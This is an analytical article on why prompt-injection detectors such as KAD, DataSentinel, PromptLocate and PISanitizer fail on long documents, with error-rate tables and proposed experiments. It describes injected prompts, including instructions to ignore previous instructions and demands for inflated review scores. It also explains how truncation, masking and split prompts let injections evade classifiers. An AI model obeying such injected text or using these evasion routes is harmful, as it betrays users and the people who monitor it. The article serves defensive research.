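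A known-answer detector could use the probability of the key as its score. If that probability is low on long clean documents but even lower on contaminated ones, a threshold chosen on documents of similar length might separate the two. The published results on long documents include only FPR and FNR for DataSentinel, so whether this would work is unknown. It is worth trying because the verdicts alone still carry some information in the code-review result.

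### Detectors that miss every attack

Three detectors missing from the table each gave nearly every document the same verdict. A classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model, flagged all of them. Protect AI's DeBERTa classifier and the small classifier on text embeddings passed all of them, so both have an FPR of 0% and an FNR of 100%. J is 0 for all three detectors.

A developer who installs a detector that flags everything finds out on the first day, because the application refuses every document. A detector that passes everything is more dangerous because it causes no complaints or errors, so the developer may assume the application is safe until an attack succeeds. A trial on clean documents alone would never reveal this failure.

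DeBERTa may have missed the attacks because they were cut from its input. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of fourteen detectors, limits Protect AI's classifiers to 512 tokens and truncates longer inputs, so an injected prompt on the tenth page would never reach them. Truncation may not be the only cause. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that harmless surrounding text pushes the score from the second version of Protect AI's classifier towards zero, while meaningless padding of the same length raises it.

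On long documents, the first version of Prompt Guard misses between 37% and 98% of the attacks, while the second flags between 41% and 95% of the clean documents. On short texts, the first version had instead flagged most of the clean ones. A detector's errors on short texts evidently don't predict whether it will miss attacks or raise false alarms on long ones.

Liu and colleagues conclude that existing detectors struggle to tell injected prompts from harmless long text. This is true of the known-answer detectors and several classifiers, but it understates the performance of PIShield, which caught 87% of the contaminated code changes with no false alarms. PIShield uses a model's internal activations, so the information needed to detect this attack is at least sometimes present in a model that has processed the whole document. Three researchers worked on both LongPIBench and PIShield, so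 an independent team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the ranking.

### Real documents

KAD and DataSentinel also had high false positive rates on real documents, so the errors are unlikely to come from some peculiarity of documents that GPT-5 wrote. KAD again flagged everything. DataSentinel's false positive rate was 100% on papers, 94% on résumés, 85% on emails and 63% on code changes. It missed 7% of the contaminated emails and no other contaminated documents.

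The next table gives J for both sets, with the synthetic documents first and the real ones second.

| Detector | Papers | Résumés | Emails | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAD | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| DataSentinel | 0 / 0 | 0.01 / 0.06 | 0.09 / 0.08 | 0.46 / 0.37 |
| PIShield | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.55 / 0.26 | 0.15 / 0.33 | 0.87 / 0.82 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.54 / 0.38 | 0.65 / 0.73 | 0.36 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.53 |
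| Prompt Guard | 0.34 / 0.42 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.01 / 0 | 0.63 / 0.55 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.25 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 0.51 | 0.05 / 0 | 0.22 / 0.54 |

The two sets give similar results for the known-answer detectors. The small gap on emails appears in both, so it is probably not due to chance, but it is far too small to be useful. The other detectors show a similar pattern in both sets, but their numbers differ more. PIShield's J is half as high on real résumés as on synthetic ones, because it missed 74% of the attacks in the real résumés and 45% in the synthetic ones.

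The Enron emails are a particularly good test of false alarms. They were written two decades before anybody had a language model to attack, so none of them can contain a deliberate prompt injection, and every clean Enron thread that DataSentinel flagged is a false alarm.

The use of a single attack doesn't affect the FPRs, because they are measured on clean documents. Another attack could change the FNRs of PIShield or Prompt Guard considerably, but it couldn't reduce KAD's false alarms.

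### A second set of measurements

In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already found the same failure in DataSentinel. They randomly drew 100 examples from each of six datasets in LongBench, a standard collection of long texts for testing language models. The datasets cover research papers, encyclopedia articles, government reports, news and computer code, with contexts of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens.

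The attack differed from the one in LongPIBench. It consisted of the combined attack from the 2023 benchmark, inserted at a random position and followed by an instruction to output a particular answer. Without a defense, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave that answer in 27% to 97% of cases, depending on the dataset.

| Detector | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 100% on all six datasets | 0% on all six |
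| Attention Tracker | 100% on all six datasets | 0% on all six |
| Prompt Guard | 0% on all six datasets | 50% to 99% |

The errors follow the same pattern as in LongPIBench. DataSentinel flagged all 600 clean contexts, so J is again 0. Prompt Guard raised no false alarms but missed most of the attacks. It did best on news articles and worst on sets of Wikipedia paragraphs. Geng and colleagues did not test KAD.

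DataSentinel's FPR on code is 100% here but 54% to 63% in LongPIBench. The gap is larger for Attention Tracker, which flagged at most 53% of the clean documents in LongPIBench. The attacks can't explain either gap, since FPRs are measured on clean text. For DataSentinel, the most likely cause is the documents. A LongBench example is a long piece of source code that the model has to continue, while a code review mixes code with descriptions and comments, and the two may also differ in length. For Attention Tracker, the threshold and the model whose attention it measures could also matter. The lower figures may not hold for a developer's own documents.

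Geng and colleagues also measured how such errors affect an application that answers questions from several documents and tries to repair flagged text. They paired each detector with AttnTrace, which finds the passages that most influence a model's answer, and deleted those passages whenever the detector flagged the text.

When DataSentinel was the detector, the application deleted passages from every clean context, and its answer score fell from 0.59 to 0.40. A detector that flags everything therefore makes answers worse even if the application never refuses a document. With Prompt Guard, the score on clean contexts stayed at 0.59, but the attack still succeeded in 56% of cases, compared with 66% without a defence.

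Geng and colleagues conclude from these results that the best existing detectors can't accurately identify contaminated long contexts. They tested three detectors and had an interest in the outcome, because they propose a competing defence that cleans text without first detecting an attack. PIShield, which they didn't test, did better in LongPIBench. But the conclusion holds for DataSentinel in both studies. The studies share one author, Jinyuan Jia, who also helped to design DataSentinel. The same mistake in running the detector could therefore have affected both studies, and a test by an unconnected team would help to rule this out.

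### Larger detection LLMs

Both known-answer detectors probably ran on small models. DataSentinel's default detection LLM has 7 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues say they evaluated defences with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neither study tried the off-the-shelf test with a large commercial model.

This is a serious gap, because on short texts KAD raised fewer false alarms with GPT-4 than with Mistral-7B. A large recent model might well repeat a seven-letter key after reading a 10,000-token paper. The 100% in the table therefore applies to small detection LLMs and may not extend to others.

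A developer can first run the test on 100 clean documents from the application, at their full length, and count how often the key is missing. If the model omits the key in most cases, the detector is not useful in that form, however well it performs on contaminated documents. If the model returns the key every time, the true FPR is probably below 4%, and the developer can go on to test contaminated documents.

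The second step is necessary because a large model may ignore injected prompts and return the key on contaminated documents too. Switching to such a model would replace a detector that flags every document with one that passes them all.

### Matched short and long texts

LongPIBench and LongBench differ from the short tests in their documents, tasks and attacks as well as their length, so comparing results on them with DataSentinel's original error rates can't isolate the effect of length. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) used a tighter design. They took 694 questions, each with a short passage that contains the answer, and made a long version of every passage.

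To lengthen each passage, the researchers kept the sentence with the answer and had GPT-5.4-mini write 1,500 to 2,000 words of background before it and as many after it, without giving the answer away. The long versions average 4,032 words (4,927 tokens), while the short passages in such tests usually have 100 to 300 words. The researchers then ran the same five attacks on both the short and long versions.

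None of the defences tested in the paper is a known-answer detector. The closest are INDIRECT-PIA and MELON, which look for attacks. INDIRECT-PIA is the paper's label for a fine-tuned detector that also removes the attacks it finds. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's task hidden, and reports an attack if the model behaves the same way. RAGDefender groups passages by similarity and discards suspicious ones. "Reminder" and "Instructional" are warnings in the prompt. MINE, the paper's own method, keeps only the sentences most relevant to the question.

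The table gives the average ASR on short texts, then on long ones, for three backend LLMs.

| Defence | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% → 87% | 70% → 76% | 76% → 73% |
| Reminder | 90% → 85% | 43% → 81% | 71% → 71% |
| Instructional | 86% → 87% | 51% → 80% | 65% → 59% |
| RAGDefender | 83% → 87% | 52% → 81% | 69% → 66% |
| MELON | 46% → 21% | 14% → 11% | 16% → 12% |
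| INDIRECT-PIA | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| MINE | 0.5% → 1.6% | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0.5% → 0.7% |

Phan and colleagues stress how much worse the two warnings and RAGDefender perform on longer texts. But the large increases in error rate all occur with one backend LLM, Llama-3.1-70B. With the other two, the same defences' error rates changed by six points or less, and some fell slightly. Length seems to hurt these defences mainly where they had been somewhat effective on short texts.

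The result for INDIRECT-PIA is more relevant to detection. Its ASR stayed at zero, and the share of questions that the application answered correctly changed by less than four percentage points with each backend. This suggests that a trained detector can remain effective with about 4,000 words of surrounding text. However, the longest documents in the other two studies are several times longer.

An ASR of zero warrants the same suspicion as an FNR of zero, because a defence can remove the answer along with the attack. One of the five attacks uses an invented conversation to lead from the passage to the attacker's request. Against it, INDIRECT-PIA kept the ASR at zero, but the application answered only 4% to 18% of the questions correctly on short texts and 20% to 26% on long ones. With no attack and no defence, Llama-3.1-70B answered 93% correctly on short passages.

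The study doesn't report its detectors' error rates on clean texts, so it can't show whether false alarms increase with length. Running KAD and DataSentinel on the clean short passages from the 694 pairs, and then on their long versions, would give two FPRs for the same questions. A third set, lengthened by human writers, could show whether the model's writing style contributed to any difference.

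## Why long documents defeat the test

On long documents, the detection LLM usually fails to return the key even when the text is clean, which triggers a false alarm. The size, wording or position of an injected prompt can't cause these false alarms, because a clean document doesn't contain one. Some explanations that researchers have proposed for detectors in general concern the injected prompt, but for a known-answer detector, those explanations predict misses rather than false alarms.

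### A small injected prompt in a large document

In *PISanitizer*, Geng and colleagues say that detection is difficult in long contexts because the injected instruction makes up only a small part of the text. In *LongPIBench*, Liu and colleagues call this dilution and list it as a plausible factor. This explanation makes most sense for a detector that gives the whole text a single score. If 130 words look suspicious and 7,000 look harmless, the score may barely differ from that of a clean document, and the detector may miss the attack.

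In a known-answer test, dilution would leave the injected prompt with too little influence to stop the detection LLM from returning the key. The FNR would then rise with length, while the FPR would stay about the same. KAD and DataSentinel mostly showed the opposite pattern, so dilution can't explain their failure.

False alarms on long documents could be hiding some dilution, where the surrounding text weakens the injected prompt. If the model never returns the key, the test flags every document, so it can't miss an attack, however weak the injected prompt is. Misses might start to appear if a developer got the model to return the key on long clean documents.

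Other results suggest that an injected prompt remains largely effective in a long text. The simplest attack in *LongPIBench* is a single sentence asking for a score of 8 or 9. It worked on all 100 synthetic papers with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on 48% of them with GPT-4o. However, a model can follow that prompt and still review the paper, whereas a known-answer test detects an injected prompt only if it stops the model from outputting the key. The attack in *PISanitizer* competes more directly with the user's task, because the attacker wants a particular answer instead of the right one. With no separator, it succeeded against the same Llama model in 31% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

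Geng and colleagues' method also depends on the model's reaction to the injected prompt. They tell Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do whatever the context says, measure how much attention each token receives when the model starts its response, and delete passages that receive unusually high attention. On contexts of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, this removed 90% of the injected tokens on average, but less than one token from the average clean context. These are the designers' own results, but they suggest that a small model can react to a short injected prompt in a long text, and that clean text doesn't cause the same reaction.

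### A detection instruction that loses its hold

Thousands of tokens might instead weaken the effect of the detection instruction that comes before them. The model might then summarise the document, continue it or comment on it, and leave out the key. If so, KAD would raise false alarms on clean text but miss few injections, since the key would be missing on contaminated text too. KAD's error rates fit this pattern, but they would also fit any other fault that stops the model from returning the key.

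Several researchers have measured how models perform as their input grows, though not with a detection instruction. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that models got worse at using evidence as the input got longer, even when blank space replaced the irrelevant text. Performance also fell when the evidence was at the beginning and end of the input. Blank space lowered performance less than ordinary text did, so both the length and the content of the added text seem to matter.

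The detection instruction comes at the beginning, which should help. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) summarises earlier work on question answering, in which models did best with information at the start or end of the input and worst with information in the middle. It also notes that a rule the model must always follow differs from a fact it has to look up. A known-answer test involves both, because the model must obey the instruction and copy a random string from it.

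Some evidence suggests that length alone does little harm. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) describes an experiment in which models processed many items in one prompt. Padding each item with repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky more than doubled the average length, but success rates stayed broadly similar when the number of items was held constant. However, the padding was repetitive and labeled as irrelevant, so a model could probably ignore it more easily than a research paper.

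Competing content may reduce accuracy more than length does. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes a study in which models had to track values that the text kept updating. At a fixed length, one model's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two values to below 5% with 46. In a known-answer test, requests and questions in the clean document might compete in this way. If so, documents with many requests should cause the most false alarms. The results on long documents don't fit this well, because DataSentinel flagged every clean paper but only 77% of the synthetic email threads, which probably contain more requests.

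*Instruction Capacity* also cites LongGenBench, a test in which models noticeably departed from their instructions after writing about 4,000 tokens. A known-answer test needs only a few tokens of output, so this result has little bearing on it.

Small models don't generally stop following instructions at these lengths. In *PISanitizer*, Geng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 30 Wikipedia paragraphs and a summary of one of them, and the model picked the right paragraph in all 100 cases. On clean contexts, repeating the target instruction after the text raised the scores on two question-answering datasets from 0.32 to 0.37 and from 0.59 to 0.62, lowered the score on code from 0.42 to 0.34, and hardly changed the other three. If the original instruction came before the text, as in their formal description, it had apparently kept most of its effect.

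The detection instruction may be more fragile than an instruction to summarise a report because it tells the model to ignore the text that follows rather than use it. A 10,000-token paper may be a strong cue to do something with the paper. This is a guess, but a developer can test it by asking the model to repeat the key and then name the document's subject. If the key reappears, the original wording was at least partly responsible for the failure. But the new wording might not make a good detector, because a model that does both tasks might also return the key and then obey the attacker.

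Research on instructions about how a model should do its work suggests testing the wording as well as the placement. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models followed instructions in a tool's description 26% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt repeated the same instructions. An instruction's content explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as its position did.

Repeating the detection instruction after the document might therefore reduce false alarms, but it might also increase misses by making an injected prompt less likely to override the instruction. When Geng and colleagues repeated the target instruction, the attack success rate of the combined attack fell from 92% to 77% on questions about research papers, but rose from 91% to 98% on news summaries and from 27% to 42% on finding the right paragraph. A developer who moves or repeats the detection instruction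 has to measure both error rates again.

### Fine-tuning on short texts

Short training texts can explain at most part of DataSentinel's false alarms on long documents. DataSentinel learned to return the key on brief news sentences, and this might not carry over to longer text. But KAD, which involves no training, flagged every clean document.

DataSentinel's FPR was never higher than KAD's on long documents, and on synthetic code changes it was 54%, compared with KAD's 100%. Fine-tuning on short texts may therefore have helped a little. The comparison is rough, because the two detectors may have used different base models, and DataSentinel's FPR could not have been higher than KAD's 100%.

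The training texts also differ from long documents in form. A news sentence has no headings, tables, references or code. *Passing the Test You Trained On* found that, for classifiers, the form of the training inputs mattered more than whether they included the attacker's words. PIGuard's training data included most of one set of attacks, but as short prompts. When the same attacks appeared inside tool output, PIGuard caught 52% of those that had been in its training data and 56% of those that hadn't.

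An unfamiliar form can also cause false alarms on very short texts. PIGuard gave its highest score to a one-line message confirming a password change. Stripping the markup from README files, which describe software projects, cut PIGuard's FPR on them from 25% to 6%. Two other classifiers flagged every harmless README excerpt, even though the excerpts were only 80 to 220 words long. One of them appears to be the DistilBERT classifier that flagged every clean document in *LongPIBench*, so length isn't needed to explain its false alarms there.

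These are classifiers, and a known-answer detector may react differently to markup. A simple check is to run the detector on 100-word excerpts from the application's own documents. If the key is missing from the output even for these excerpts, the documents' form or subject is a more likely cause than their length.

### The position of the injected prompt

Liu and colleagues placed the injected prompt at the front, middle or end of each *LongPIBench* document. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) against an undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

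| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Résumé screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |

In code review, moving the injected prompt from the first line to the last raised the attack success rate from 53% to 87%. The difference was much smaller for papers, and the difference for emails could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier, harmless instructions are less likely to override an injected prompt that comes later. Placing the prompt in the middle was about as effective as placing it at the end, so the results don't fit the pattern in which models neglect the middle of their input.

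These figures measure the backend LLM's behaviour, not the detector's. If a detection LLM reacted the same way, it would miss more attacks near the front of a document, just after the detection instruction. The effect can't explain false alarms, but it could matter once a developer has solved them. The success rates for prompts at the end match the main *LongPIBench* results for all four tasks, so the detector tests probably also used that position. A detector that catches attacks there may still miss the same attacks in the first line.

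### Truncation and masking in classifiers

A classifier with a 512-token limit can either truncate a longer text or split it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* followed the developers' instructions for each detector. It truncated longer texts for PIGuard and Protect AI's classifiers, while for Prompt Guard it split them into 512-token segments and used the highest score.

Truncation could account for many of Prompt Guard's misses in *PISanitizer*, if the software didn't split the text. Geng and colleagues placed the injected prompts at random positions, so a detector that read only the first 512 tokens and caught every injection there would still miss about 87% of the prompts in 4,000-token texts and 97% in 20,000-token texts. Prompt Guard missed 84% to 99% on five of the six datasets and 50% on the other, which contains news articles. Truncation could explain the 50% only if many of those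 articles were shorter. Dilution could also produce these miss rates, and separating the two causes would require comparing attacks before and after the cutoff.

Harmless text can also mask an attack that the classifier does read. *Confidently Wrong* tested this by surrounding the same injected instructions with either a coherent document or meaningless padding. The second version of Protect AI's classifier gave an average attack probability of 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text and 0.600 with the same amount of padding. Length can't explain the difference, since the same amount of text was added in both cases, and neither can truncation, since the texts were still far shorter than 512 tokens.

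Prompt Guard 2 gave scores close to zero in both conditions, so masking doesn't affect all classifiers in the same way. The experiment also used no more than roughly 100 words of surrounding text, and the effect might be different in a paper a hundred times longer. Either way, masking would make a detector miss injections, so it can't explain why a known-answer detector flags clean documents.

Truncation could cause that failure, though, if the software cuts off the beginning of the prompt. The detection LLMs discussed here accept much longer inputs than the classifiers, but a program may still impose its own limit. Without the beginning, the LLM loses the detection instruction and the key, so it can't return the key. The detector then flags every document above the limit, which matches KAD's results. If the program removes the end instead, the LLM may never receive the injected prompt, which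 leads to misses.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* describes a similar fault in Prismor, a detector built on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Prismor's documentation says to cut the whole prompt at 512 tokens, which removes the marker for where the model's answer begins from longer prompts. The evaluation avoided this by shortening only the text under test. The published results don't show that such a fault affected KAD or DataSentinel. A developer can rule it out by logging the exact input that reaches the model and checking that the key is still there.

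### Adding more of the same paper

*LongPIBench* comes closest to testing length directly in its experiment with research papers. Liu and colleagues kept the paper, attack and model the same, and gave the model either the abstract, the abstract with two randomly chosen sections, or the full paper. They changed the task instruction slightly to ask for a judgement based only on the sections supplied. The table gives the ASR for each defence.

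| Defence | Abstract | Abstract and two sections | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| Warning in the prompt | 93% | 90% | 98% |
| Delimiters around the text | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| Target instruction repeated after the text | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| SecInfer | 92% | 93% | 91% |
| PromptLocate | 13% | 19% | 45% |
| MetaSecAlign 8B | 0% | 2% | 78% |

SecInfer has the model generate several responses using different lines of reasoning. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned to ignore injected prompts. The attack worked well against most defences at every document length. Only PromptLocate and MetaSecAlign 8B were effective on abstracts, and both were much less effective on full papers.

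The figures for full papers need some caution because they equal the averages over all four *LongPIBench* tasks, although the table is supposed to cover only paper review. In the main experiment, the ASR on full papers was 56% with PromptLocate and 100% with MetaSecAlign 8B, so the real increase on papers is probably larger. If each figure is based on 100 papers, adding two sections to the abstract changes the results so little that the differences could be chance. Almost all the evidence that length matters therefore comes from the full papers.

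The experiment gives little support to dilution, at least for a model without a defence. If surrounding text weakened the injected prompt, the ASR should have fallen as the text grew, but it stayed above 90%. The added text seems to have weakened the defences instead. In MetaSecAlign 8B, the trusted instruction may have had less influence on the model, or the model's training may not have carried over to long inputs.

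The experiment tests PromptLocate, not a stand-alone detector. PromptLocate uses DataSentinel to decide whether a text is contaminated, then locates and removes the injected prompt. DataSentinel flagged every contaminated paper in the main experiment, so the attacks that succeeded on full papers must have survived the locating and removal steps. The combined ASR doesn't measure how often DataSentinel flagged clean abstracts, and that rate would be more useful for explaining its false alarms.

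Liu and colleagues say the experiment shows that adding harmless text has an effect but doesn't identify the mechanism. They think dilution, position, or both could plausibly explain it, and suggest studying the model's attention or internal representations to tell these explanations apart. For a known-answer detector, a simpler experiment on its outputs could rule out several causes.

### An experiment to separate the causes

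A researcher could start with 100 long clean documents and cut each one to 100, 500, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. Because every length would come from the same documents, differences in subject and style would matter less. Phan and colleagues used a similar pairing of short and long texts, but their long versions had between 3,376 and 4,734 words. Comparing two lengths can show that performance changes, but not whether it drops gradually or suddenly.

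Each text would appear once without an injected prompt and three times with one, at the front, middle and end. The detection instruction would come before the text, after it, or in both places. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* uses a comparable design, which varies the position of an instruction separately from the length of the file. With 5 lengths, 4 versions of the text and 3 placements of the detection instruction, 100 documents would require

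5 × 4 × 3 × 100 = 6,000 queries

for each detection LLM. At the 1.6 seconds that DataSentinel needed for a short text, that would take less than three hours, though long texts would take more time. The researcher should include both DataSentinel and its base model before fine-tuning, so that any difference between them comes from the training.

Each cause predicts a different set of results. These predictions follow from the explanations above, and several causes could operate at once.

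| Possible cause | Key on clean text | Key on contaminated text | If the detection instruction comes after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Present at every length | Present more often as length grows | Misses continue on long texts |
| Detection instruction loses its hold | Disappears as length grows | Disappears as length grows | The key returns on clean text |
| Fine-tuning on short texts | Disappears in DataSentinel but not in its base model | Usually absent in DataSentinel | Unclear, because the training used only the original order |
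| Unfamiliar form of document | Often absent even in short excerpts | Usually absent | The key may still be absent |
| Position of the injected prompt | Present at every length | Depends on the position | The most effective position may change |
| Software removes the start of the prompt | Disappears abruptly above one length | Disappears abruptly above the same length | The key returns |

Replacing some of the surrounding text with blank space or meaningless padding of the same length would show whether the content also matters. If the model omits the key only when the text is coherent, the document's content is interfering with the detection instruction. If the model also omits it when the text is blank space, length itself is a problem.

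The researcher should also keep the full output and the probability the model assigned to the key. If the output summarizes the document, this suggests that the model responded to the text instead of the detection instruction, while a damaged key means that it followed the instruction but copied the key badly. An empty output may indicate a software fault. The key's probability would show whether the effect of the detection instruction weakens gradually, long before the verdict changes.

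A developer who only wants to fix false alarms can start with the clean texts. Testing them takes 1,500 queries per model and needs no attacks. The contaminated texts become informative once the model returns the key on most of the clean ones.

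## Splitting, locating and removing

A known-answer detector that fails on a 10,000-token paper may still work on a single paragraph from it. A developer can therefore split the document into segments closer in length to the detector's training texts, test each one, and flag the document if the detector flags any of them. But a long document has many segments, and each one is another chance for a false alarm.

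### What many small tests add up to

Suppose a developer cuts a 20,000-token document into 40 segments of 500 tokens. If the detector flags a share *f* of clean segments and its errors are independent, a clean document passes only when all 40 segments pass, so

FPR per document = 1 − (1 − *f*)^40.

| FPR per segment | FPR per document |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98.5% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 0.025% | 1% |

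KAD's average FPR on short texts was about 7%, and at that rate it would flag 94% of clean documents here. DataSentinel flagged one of 700 clean short texts, which would mean flagging between 5% and 6% of clean documents. But its true rate on those texts could have been as high as 0.8%, in which case it would flag about 27%.

Errors on segments of the same document, like those on pieces of a web page, are probably not independent. An FPR of 1% per segment could mean that between 1% and 40% of clean documents are flagged, so the developer should count false alarms on whole documents. If none of 300 clean documents is flagged, the true FPR per document is probably below 1%.

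Splitting also changes the FNR, partly because a false alarm on a clean segment can flag a contaminated document. Suppose the injected prompt lies within one of a document's 40 segments, and the detector misses 20% of such segments and flags 1% of clean ones. The document passes only if the detector misses the injected prompt and raises no false alarm on the other 39 segments. The FNR therefore falls from 20% to 0.20 × 0.99³⁹, or about 14%, although the detector recognises injected prompts no better than before. The FPR rises from 1% to 33%, so Youden's J (1 − FPR − FNR) drops from 0.79 to 0.53.

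Liu and colleagues tried different segment sizes with the detectors in LongPIBench. For most detectors, larger segments raised the FNR and lowered the FPR, and no size gave a good balance between the two. The lower FPR is expected, since larger segments mean fewer tests. For known-answer detectors, though, the FPR must start to rise again at some length, because KAD flagged every clean document when it received the whole text. A developer can look for the best size by measuring the FPR on clean segments of different lengths, such as 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and calculating the rate per document for each.

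Zou and colleagues also split long texts for detectors that can't process them whole. InjecGuard, a fine-tuned classifier, flagged at most 2% of clean texts in each of four datasets of short texts, but 13% and 33% in two datasets of long texts. Splitting is a likely cause, although the long texts also came from different sources. PIGuard raised no false alarms on the long texts but missed every attack in them, so small segments don't guarantee a low FNR either.

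The tests also take time. At 1.6 seconds per query, DataSentinel would need about a minute for 40 segments, unless the developer tests several at once.

### Cuts in the wrong place

A cut in the middle of an injected prompt can leave neither half with enough of the instruction to divert the detection LLM. A cut can also make ordinary text look like an instruction. For example, if the sentence "The old manual told operators to ignore the alarm and restart the pump" is split just before "ignore", the second segment reads like an order.

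Overlapping segments help with the first problem. The authority message in LongPIBench has about 130 words, or perhaps 170 tokens. If each 500-token segment repeats the last 200 tokens of the one before, at least one segment contains the whole message. The 20,000-token document then needs 66 segments instead of 40, which takes longer and creates more opportunities for false alarms. An injected prompt longer than the overlap may still be split so that no segment contains all of it.

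An attacker can also split the prompt on purpose. *PromptLocate* describes a test with reviews of 30 products, in which the attacker spread one injected prompt over three consecutive reviews and left seven others clean, to make a summary call the product poor quality. "Tailored" is the version of DataSentinel with extra training on incomplete pieces of text.

| Method | Combined attack, FPR / FNR | NeuralExec, FPR / FNR |
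|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel on each review | 60% / 69% | 19% / 82% |
| Tailored DataSentinel on each review | 44% / 32% | 68% / 64% |
| PromptLocate's search | 1% / 2% | 0% / 4% |

Under the combined attack, DataSentinel flagged 60% of the clean reviews and only 31% of the contaminated ones, which is worse than flagging reviews at random. The tailored version did better on that attack but still made too many errors to be useful. PromptLocate's search used the same tailored detector and made almost no errors, because it tested the reviews in groups.

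### How PromptLocate searches

PromptLocate finds the injected prompt in a text that a detector has already flagged, so the application can delete it and use the rest. It first splits each sentence wherever two neighbouring words have sufficiently different embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model). This makes a boundary more likely to fall where the attacker's text begins. In one test, the segments averaged about 11 words, and 72% of those with any injected text contained only injected text, compared with 55% when splitting by sentence.

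Segments this short are hard to judge alone. Under the combined attack, DataSentinel missed 81% of contaminated segments, and the tailored version missed 63%. PromptLocate therefore gives the detector growing portions of the text, each starting at the beginning, and looks for the shortest one that the detector flags. The last segment of that portion presumably completes the attacker's instruction.

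PromptLocate finds an injected instruction by binary search, halving the remaining possibilities with every query. Suppose a page has eight segments and the instruction is in the sixth. The detector passes segments 1–4, flags 1–6 and passes 1–5, so adding segment 6 must have triggered the flag. PromptLocate deletes that segment and tests the remaining text. If the detector still flags it, the search starts again.

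The detector tends to miss any data in the injected prompt, such as a second film review to classify. PromptLocate looks for them just after each instruction segment by checking whether they fit the surrounding text. Let *t* be the target instruction, *c* the clean text so far, *d* the suspected data, and *r* the text that follows. A small language model, GPT-2, supplies the probabilities for the score

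ln P(*r* | *t* ‖ *c*) − ln P(*r* | *t* ‖ *c* ‖ *d*).

A positive score means *r* is less likely with *d* in front of it, which suggests that *d* doesn't belong there. PromptLocate deletes the shortest *d* that has a positive score and whose removal makes the detector pass the text under examination. If no *d* meets both conditions, it deletes everything up to the next instruction segment or the end of the document.

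PromptLocate works well on short texts. For each of seven existing attacks, at least 95% of the words it removed were injected, and it removed at least 95% of the injected words. On sentiment analysis, attacks reduced the backend LLM's accuracy from 0.94 to 0.40, and deleting the located text raised it to 0.88. PromptLocate also found most of the injected text in each of eight adaptive attacks, including one that put the data before the instruction and one that scattered full stops through the injected prompt.

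### Where PromptLocate fails on long documents

Liu and colleagues tested PromptLocate in LongPIBench with the authority message, using DataSentinel for the initial detection. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) without a defence, then with PromptLocate.

| Task | Synthetic documents | Real documents |
|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 100% → 56% | 100% → 87% |
| Résumé screening | 100% → 32% | 42% → 26% |
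| Email summary | 97% → 45% | 100% → 23% |
| Code review | 94% → 47% | 100% → 31% |

The figures without the defense for synthetic emails and code changes are higher than the 70% and 87% that Liu and colleagues report elsewhere for the same model and attack, so the size of the improvement on those two tasks is uncertain.

DataSentinel flagged every contaminated paper, so all the failures on papers came from locating or removing the injection. It missed 14% of the synthetic emails, but that explains at most 14 of the 45 percentage points.

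The published results don't identify the cause. PromptLocate begins its search only if its tailored detector also flags the text, so if that detector returns the key, the injected prompt stays in place. The detector may also detect some attacks better than others, because its extra training segments all came from the combined attack, which tells the model to ignore previous instructions. The authority message contains no such instruction. It also contains three demands for a score of 8 or 9, so deleting one leaves two. A developer can narrow down the cause by logging what PromptLocate deletes from each document.

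In the tests for PISanitizer, a competing defence, Geng and colleagues found the opposite failure. With PromptLocate, the combined attack succeeded in at most 5% of cases on each of six long datasets, but the application also did much worse on clean text. Its score on questions about research papers fell from 0.32 to 0.09, and its accuracy at picking the right paragraph out of 30 fell from 100% to 27%. Processing each clean context took more than ten minutes, compared with under ten seconds without a defence.

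A detector that flags text for being long could produce all three results. Suppose it flags anything over 2,000 tokens. The search finds the segment where the text exceeds that length and deletes it. The next segment moves into its place, and the search deletes it too. This continues until the remaining text is within the limit. By then, the method has kept the beginning of the document and deleted most of the rest, including any injected prompt in the deleted text.

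The slow speed fits this explanation. A 10,000-word document has roughly 900 segments of 11 words, and a binary search finds one of them in about ten queries, so removing 500 segments takes about 5,000 queries. On short texts, by contrast, PromptLocate averaged 11 seconds on a modest graphics card. Geng and colleagues confirm that PromptLocate removed many clean tokens, but not that it removed them in this order.

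### How PISanitizer uses attention

Like a known-answer test, PISanitizer deliberately lets injected instructions divert a model. But it ignores the model's answer and examines which parts of the text the model attended to, so it doesn't first need to judge whether the document contains an injection.

1. Give an open model the document with an instruction to do anything the text tells it to do.
2. Have the model produce a single token, and record how much attention that token pays to each token of the document.
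3. In each layer of the model, average the attention over the heads, the parallel units that compute it. Keep the highest layer average for each token.
4. Smooth these values along the text, find the peaks, and merge peaks that are close together, by default within about ten tokens.
5. Delete the run of tokens with the highest peak if that peak exceeds a threshold. Otherwise leave the document unchanged.
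6. Repeat until there is nothing to delete, up to five times, in case the document contains several injected prompts.

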